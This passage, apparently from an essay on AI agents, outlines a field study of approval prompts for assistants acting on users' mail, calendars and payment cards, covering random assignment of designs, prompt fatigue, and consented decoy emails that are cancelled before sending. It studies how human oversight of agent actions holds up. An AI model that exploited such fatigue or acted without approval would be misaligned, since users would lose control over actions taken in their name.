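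To find out, researchers would need to follow people using their own mail, calendars and cards for months. At that assumed rate, 1,000 people would produce about 300 bad prompts in a month, enough to compare designs. They would have to assign the designs at random, because people who choose strict settings probably differ from those who don't. They could also learn whether users ever revise their rules, and how many get tired of prompts and turn them off.

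Approval records alone don't show what people wanted, so researchers would have to show users the sent email or receipt later, ask whether they had wanted it, and also look for actions users reversed. Researchers couldn't ethically plant a damaging action in someone's real mailbox, but with the user's advance consent, they could occasionally have the assistant propose an email to an address the researchers control, record whether the user approves it, and cancel it before it is sent.
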